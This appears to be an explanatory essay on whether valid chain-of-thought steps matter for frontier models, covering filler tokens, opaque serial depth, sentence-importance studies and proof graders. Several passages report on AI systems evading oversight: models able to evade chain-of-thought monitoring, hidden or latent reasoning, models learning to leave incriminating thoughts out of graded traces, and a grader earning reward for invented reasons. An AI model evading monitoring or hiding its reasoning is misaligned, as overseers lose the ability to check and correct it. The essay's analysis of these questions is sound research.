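When chain of thought doesn't improve accuracy on a task, we still can't tell how much wrong steps hurt. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly without writing steps. When it writes steps, half of its traces are valid and half are invalid, and it answers correctly after 90% of the valid traces and 30% of the invalid ones. Its overall accuracy is still 60%, so the comparison shows no effect, even though the model is three times as likely to be right after a valid trace as after an invalid one.

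## Frontier models: what carries over from small experiments

The experiments that best separate the content of reasoning steps from their form use very small models. Puduppully and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters. DeepSeek V3, a large open-weight model, has 671 billion, of which about 37 billion are used for any one token. Small and large models also differ in ways other than size, and those differences do not all have effects in the same direction. The effects in the table are inferences from the smaller experiments.

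| What is different about frontier models | Likely effect on how much correct steps matter |
|---|---|
| They learned mathematics and much else in pretraining | Less. They can repair a bad step or do without it, and wrong examples have existing skills to overcome |
| They write traces in ordinary language | Probably more, because human text ties words and numbers to their usual meanings. But no program can check every step, so validity is harder to measure |
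| They go through reinforcement learning on a large scale | Uncertain. Training favours whatever leads to right answers, which may or may not be valid steps |
| Their answers often contain working of their own | Less for the trace, because the model can redo the calculation in the answer |
| Developers may hide their traces or show only a summary | None on the model, but outsiders can't alter or check what they can't see |
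| People give them harder problems | More. Longer chains of dependent steps leave less room for guessing or for working silently |

Pretraining and problem difficulty have the most strongly opposed effects on how much a frontier model gains from written steps. It can solve many problems in one pass that a small model can solve only by writing out steps, but people also use it for problems far harder than any in the small experiments. How well the small-scale results carry over therefore depends largely on how hard a problem a large model can solve without writing out steps.

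### How much large models can do without writing

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested thirteen large models with reasoning switched off. The models saw ten solved examples and had to answer immediately. The tasks were arithmetic with five to seven nested operations and multiplication of two four-digit numbers. In a second condition, the numbers from 1 to 100 appeared as filler between the question and the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for seven of the models.

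| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7 | 91.7 | 65.7 | 72.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2 | 26.2 | 33.2 | 30.9 |
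| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.5 made almost no mistakes on arithmetic that GPT-5.2 got right less than a quarter of the time. Baherwani and colleagues warn against using the table to rank models, because they could not control how each provider ran its model. Outsiders also have to trust that a closed model's setting for turning off reasoning works. If the figures are right, though, a faulty trace on a problem of this size would be weak evidence about whether GPT-5.5 needs correct steps, since it can find the answer without a trace.

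The small word-problem models could also solve short problems without writing out intermediate steps. A test of whether those steps must be correct therefore has to use problems that the model gets wrong when it answers immediately. Many grade-school problems may now be too easy to test a frontier model this way.

Filler raised Opus 4.5's accuracy by 10 to 11 points on both tasks but had no effect on Qwen3-235B's. The 30-point gain for Opus 4.6 is less reliable because the researchers could not insert text into that model's answers, and they caution that its results may reflect which responses ended up in the sample. They also describe the gains from filler as small compared with those from explicit reasoning on the same problems.

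Some of the gain from filler may have nothing to do with extra computation. On multiplication without examples, filler still helped Qwen3-235B when the researchers prevented the filler positions from reading the question, so the model could not have used those positions to work on that particular problem. The types of filler that did the most harm without examples, such as random numbers, helped most when the prompt contained five or ten examples.

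### Intermediate results that never reach the page

*Reading Between the Dots* reports that filler tokens help much more on systems of equations than on adding two facts, where the gains were small. One such system includes the equations ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21 and asks for 3da − 79. The solution goes through 51, 102, 81 and 243 to reach 164. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on these problems from 31% to 61%, and that of Kimi K2, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, from 18% to 36%.

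This result is consistent with the theory that filler can't supply serial steps, because the chain is short enough to fit in one pass even though each value depends on the one before. When the model answered without filler, the researchers could read the earlier values from its activations in earlier layers and the answer from later ones. With filler, the values appeared in the same layer order but were spread over many positions. With a written chain of thought, each value appeared in the activations just before the model wrote it down. The filler seems to have given the model more positions in which to use its usual one-pass method, without making it derive the answer step by step.

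The researchers also swapped this hidden content between pairs of problems with the same arithmetic but a different middle value (81 in the example), replacing the stored activations at the filler positions in one problem with those from the other. The model's answer changed 35% of the time. The other problem's answer rose from about 236th to 15th in the model's ranking of possible outputs, and the model gave exactly that answer in 6% of cases.

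This is a swapped-trace experiment on activations instead of text. The written tokens were dots in both problems, but the answer depended partly on what the model had stored in its activations at those dots. Filler gains in large models are therefore evidence that models can sometimes solve short problems without visible reasoning, but poor evidence that they can do so without intermediate results.

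Repeating the question also adds text without adding reasoning. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025), repeating the prompt improved accuracy in 47 of 70 model-benchmark combinations and lowered it in none. On one custom test, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21% to 97%. Padding the prompt with periods to the same length did not help, so the added length alone does not explain the gain. Repetition probably helps because a language model reads from left to right, so it can interpret the start of the second copy having already read the whole prompt. The repeated words are true of the problem but contain no new results, so this gain belongs between the claims about format and those about intermediate steps.

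### The longest calculation that can bypass the text

Tests without written reasoning measure what models do on particular tasks, while *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses a model's design to calculate a ceiling on its unwritten reasoning. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations a model can carry out between one readable point and the next. An ordinary language model's readable points are its tokens, so the relevant chain is the longest one inside a single forward pass.

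Depth is the number of steps that must happen in sequence, where each step is a simple operation on one or two numbers, such as an addition. Adding four numbers in pairs takes two steps. The paper works through a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output. The first layer multiplies and applies a simple function, for a depth of 2. The second multiplies, adds four numbers and applies the function, for a depth of 4. The output multiplies and adds four numbers, for a depth of 3, which brings the total to 9.

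For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the same method gives a depth of at most 11,662 at the model's maximum text length. Doubling the length adds only 20. The model cannot necessarily perform 11,662 steps of reasoning without writing them out, because much of the depth comes from adding up long lists of numbers inside each layer. The figure is also an upper bound and doesn't measure how well training used the available depth.

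A model that writes a thousand-token trace can run up to a thousand chains of 11,662 dependent operations in sequence, or about 11.7 million operations in total, but something must pass through the text between one chain and the next.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a stricter rule for what counts as readable. The model must have learned to produce the tokens from material that people can understand, and later changes must not have added new symbols without such a meaning or turned the tokens into a code for something else. They also count operations differently, so their figures are not comparable with those for Gemma above. For a standard transformer with L layers, a width of d and a text of S tokens, they estimate

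depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

with both logarithms rounded up. A model with 100 layers, a width of 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens would have a depth of 100 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 8,200. Doubling the width would add 400, while doubling the number of layers would double the total.

Developers have scaled models mostly in ways that add little depth. Sheffield and colleagues find no open-weight reasoning model with a depth above 17,000, and they find that depth has grown only slowly in recent years. They do not know the depth of closed models but would be surprised if any were more than twice as deep. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This is good support for applying the fixed-depth theorems to current models, since frontier models are far larger than small models but not enormously deeper.

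A different architecture could change this. Some experimental models use latent reasoning, feeding their internal activations back to the first layer instead of writing a token. A thousand such steps would give the example model a depth of 8.2 million without producing any text for a reader to check. Repeating a block of layers has a similar but usually smaller effect, and Sheffield and colleagues mention press reports that Astra may do this. They think Astra could be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models.

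Opaque serial depth is relevant to whether a model needs to write out its reasoning, but not to whether that reasoning must be correct. Sheffield and colleagues count tokens as readable even if reinforcement learning has garbled the text, because they want a measure that developers can calculate before training. A model would therefore have the same depth whether it reasoned in a private shorthand or wrote flawless proofs.

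OpenAI's tests of Astra suggest that both limits matter. In its safety overview, OpenAI reports that Astra-class models could evade chain-of-thought monitoring under adversarial conditions, mostly when told to do so. It has seen no evidence of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text, and it thinks the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning. A model could most easily leave out its steps on those tasks.

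### Which sentences change the answer

When a model needs its reasoning trace to solve a problem, some sentences in the trace matter more than others. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a mid-sized reasoning model. They chose ten competition problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences. This experiment tested a model near the limit of its ability, whereas the error-insertion study by von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had solved.

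The researchers restarted each trace at every sentence 100 times. In one condition, they kept the sentence and let the model continue. In the other, they removed it, and the model wrote something else in its place. They kept only the replacements that differed in meaning from the original, and compared the two sets of final answers:

importance = sum over answers of p(without) × ln [p(without) / p(with)].

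Here p(with) and p(without) are the shares of continuations that give a particular answer with and without the original sentence. Suppose there are two possible answers, and a sentence raises the share of correct continuations from 40% to 80%. Its importance is 0.4 ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38. If the share is 80% with or without the sentence, its importance is zero.

Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt scored higher on this measure than sentences that recalled a fact or did a calculation. But calculations had the largest effect when Bogdan and colleagues used an older method, in which they stopped the model after each sentence and made it answer immediately. Together, the results seem to give mixed support to the view that the structure of a trace matters more than its intermediate results.

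The two results fit together if a plan determines which calculations follow. One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first assumes that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary, so the right answer is 19. A sentence that makes the model recheck the leading digit can change the outcome. After rechecking it, the model will probably subtract one from 20 even if someone deletes its first attempt at the subtraction, so the subtraction will get a low score even though the answer depends on it.

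The researchers also examined the model's internals in two ways. They found that some attention heads, the components that determine which earlier text a token draws on, concentrated on a few earlier sentences, mostly plans, doubts and checks. They also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how later sentences changed. In 19 of the 20 traces, these changes agreed with the results of restarting the trace, but the average correlation was only 0.20.

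*Thought Branches* (2025) addresses a weakness in the restarting method. Deleting an idea once understates its importance, because a reasoning model often writes it again a few sentences later. Other researchers saw a similar recovery after inserting errors. The newer measure counts how often researchers must intervene to keep the idea out, then compares answers when its meaning is absent from the whole trace.

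None of these methods tests correctness directly. A replacement sentence comes from the same model and may be just as sound as the original. A low score means that the model can reach the same answer another way, not that a false calculation would work equally well. The labels also don't separate form, such as a "Wait" that could appear in any trace, from content specific to the problem, such as a plan to examine the leading digit. And 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter model are limited evidence for claims about frontier systems.

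### Proofs, where the steps are the answer

Valid reasoning is part of what a user wants from a proof. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs and then judge them valid. To address this, they trained a grader for whole proofs and used its scores as rewards.

Researchers collected 17,503 problems, mostly from olympiads and similar contests. Mathematicians scored a sample of machine-written proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for fatally flawed. A language model then learned to write a critique of each proof and predict its score. Its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the mathematicians' score.

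The grader could still earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score for invented reasons. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to judge whether the faults in a critique were real and justified the score, and multiplied the grader's reward by this judgement. The second model's average quality rating for the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. So a grader can evidently give the right score for bad reasons, much as a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

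The model that writes the proofs must also assess them. Its reward, if it follows the required format, is

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment.

The second term is high only if the model scores its own proof correctly and for valid reasons. The table is for the case where the model's critique is otherwise perfect.

| Actual quality of the proof | Score the model gives itself | Reward |
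|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a flaw always earns a higher reward than denying it, but fixing the flaw earns the highest. As the proofs improved, the grader needed harder examples. It evaluated each new proof many times, and the second model was used to confirm the faults it found. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced all human labels.

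For the contests, the system started with 64 proofs of each problem, criticised each proof 64 times and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians marked the results. The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120; the best human score was 90. On the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four of the six problems and got partial credit for another.

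These results address part of the objection that led DeepSeek to drop process rewards from its earlier R1 model. A learned grader can guide large-scale training towards rigorous mathematics, at least when its developers keep retraining it and check the reasons it gives. However, the grader scores a whole proof, whereas process reward models score each step. The results also lack a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained on final answers alone, and heavy search contributed to the contest scores.

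DeepSeekMath-V2's reward applies to the final response, which contains the proof and the self-assessment. The model reasons at length before writing that response, and the grader does not score this earlier reasoning, which may include false starts, wrong lemmas and abandoned cases. In this debate's terms, the proof is the answer and the earlier reasoning is the trace. DeepSeekMath-V2 is strong evidence that training can make valid steps more common in a model's final response, but it doesn't show whether the trace behind a rigorous proof must also be rigorous.

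### Machine-checked results in 2026

Judging research mathematics is much harder than marking olympiad proofs. In February 2026, OpenAI presented attempts at ten research-level problems in *Our First Proof submissions* and noted that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. A proof assistant such as Lean reduces this difficulty because it accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. People still have to check that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended.

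In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced results on ten long-standing problems, including bounds on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space. An internal version of Astra found the arguments. People then used it to prepare manuscripts, after which it translated each argument into Lean. According to Quartz (2026), the published files do not contain "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

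This shows that frontier models can do more than produce text that resembles reasoning, because a swapped or scrambled argument would not pass the check. It doesn't measure how often the model succeeds, and Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried without success.

The check again applies to a finished product, since Lean verified a formal version written after the model had found the argument and people had helped to write it up. OpenAI also released what it calls a model's narration of its thinking on each problem. A narration can help mathematicians understand how an idea arose, but it is a separate text and need not match the original trace line by line. Nobody has yet mechanically checked the step most relevant to the dispute, from private reasoning to the first complete argument.

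It would still be surprising if the private reasoning had been mostly false or irrelevant. A long proof needs intermediate results, and the limits on depth make it implausible that a model could find them all within single passes. But the model could also find some of them while writing the proof, as with the paths in the maze experiments.

### What developers reward

How developers reward reasoning affects what a valid reasoning trace from a frontier model would prove. If a grader scores the trace, the model may learn to write steps that get high scores. Without such a grader, valid steps must come from pretraining or from their usefulness in reaching the answer, and in either case they would be more informative than steps learned from a grader.

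Published training recipes mostly do not score the reasoning trace. According to Puduppully and colleagues, the rewards for Kimi K1.5 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero depend largely on whether the final answer is right. DeepSeekMath-V2 adds a strict assessment of the final response. OpenAI calls preserving its ability to monitor chains of thought a core research goal, but it has disclosed that automated graders accidentally scored chains of thought during some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models.

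Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. That analysis concerned monitoring, where the worry is that a model learns to leave incriminating thoughts out of its trace. Grading the trace could also affect the validity of its steps. A trace can become tidier without becoming more correct, so the readability of a frontier model's reasoning is weak evidence that its steps are sound.

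### The experiment that seems to be missing

No public study appears to have trained a frontier model on swapped or systematically corrupted traces and compared it with the same model trained on correct ones. The closest fine-tuning experiment, which tested random digits and rearranged steps in the traces, used a 32-billion-parameter model.

In the experiment closest to frontier scale, Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B with filler between question and answer, using both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Neither method gave the model a lasting advantage from filler. Reinforcement learning did make it much more likely to write some types of filler than others, and on multiplication it settled on lists of colours, fruits and NATO alphabet words. This is evidence that training a large model to write filler does not easily turn the filler into a substitute for reasoning. But filler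 lacks the form of a solution, so the experiment can't replace a comparison that uses swapped traces.

A second experiment, which comes closer to testing irrelevant reasoning, gave the same model two grade-school problems at once and had it write out its working for each. The reward encouraged it to keep its working for the second problem short compared with the first. After training, deleting the working for the first problem did not reduce accuracy on the second, but deleting the second problem's own working did. With a different reward, removing the first problem's working lowered accuracy on the second from 96.5% to 94.4%, and putting a single random token in its place restored the accuracy. A large model can therefore be sensitive to the mere presence of text in a familiar position, but the effect here was only about two percentage points.

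A proper test would start with problems that a large model usually fails without writing out intermediate steps. Researchers would train separate copies of the model on correct traces, swapped traces of the same length, traces with consistent errors, filler, or answers alone, then test them on longer problems before and after reinforcement learning. The final answer should be a single number, so that the model can't work through the problem in the answer itself. Cost is an obstacle, but Baherwani and colleagues updated all the parameters of a 235-billion-parameter model. An open-weight model would be enough, and researchers could read its traces in full and restart them at any sentence.
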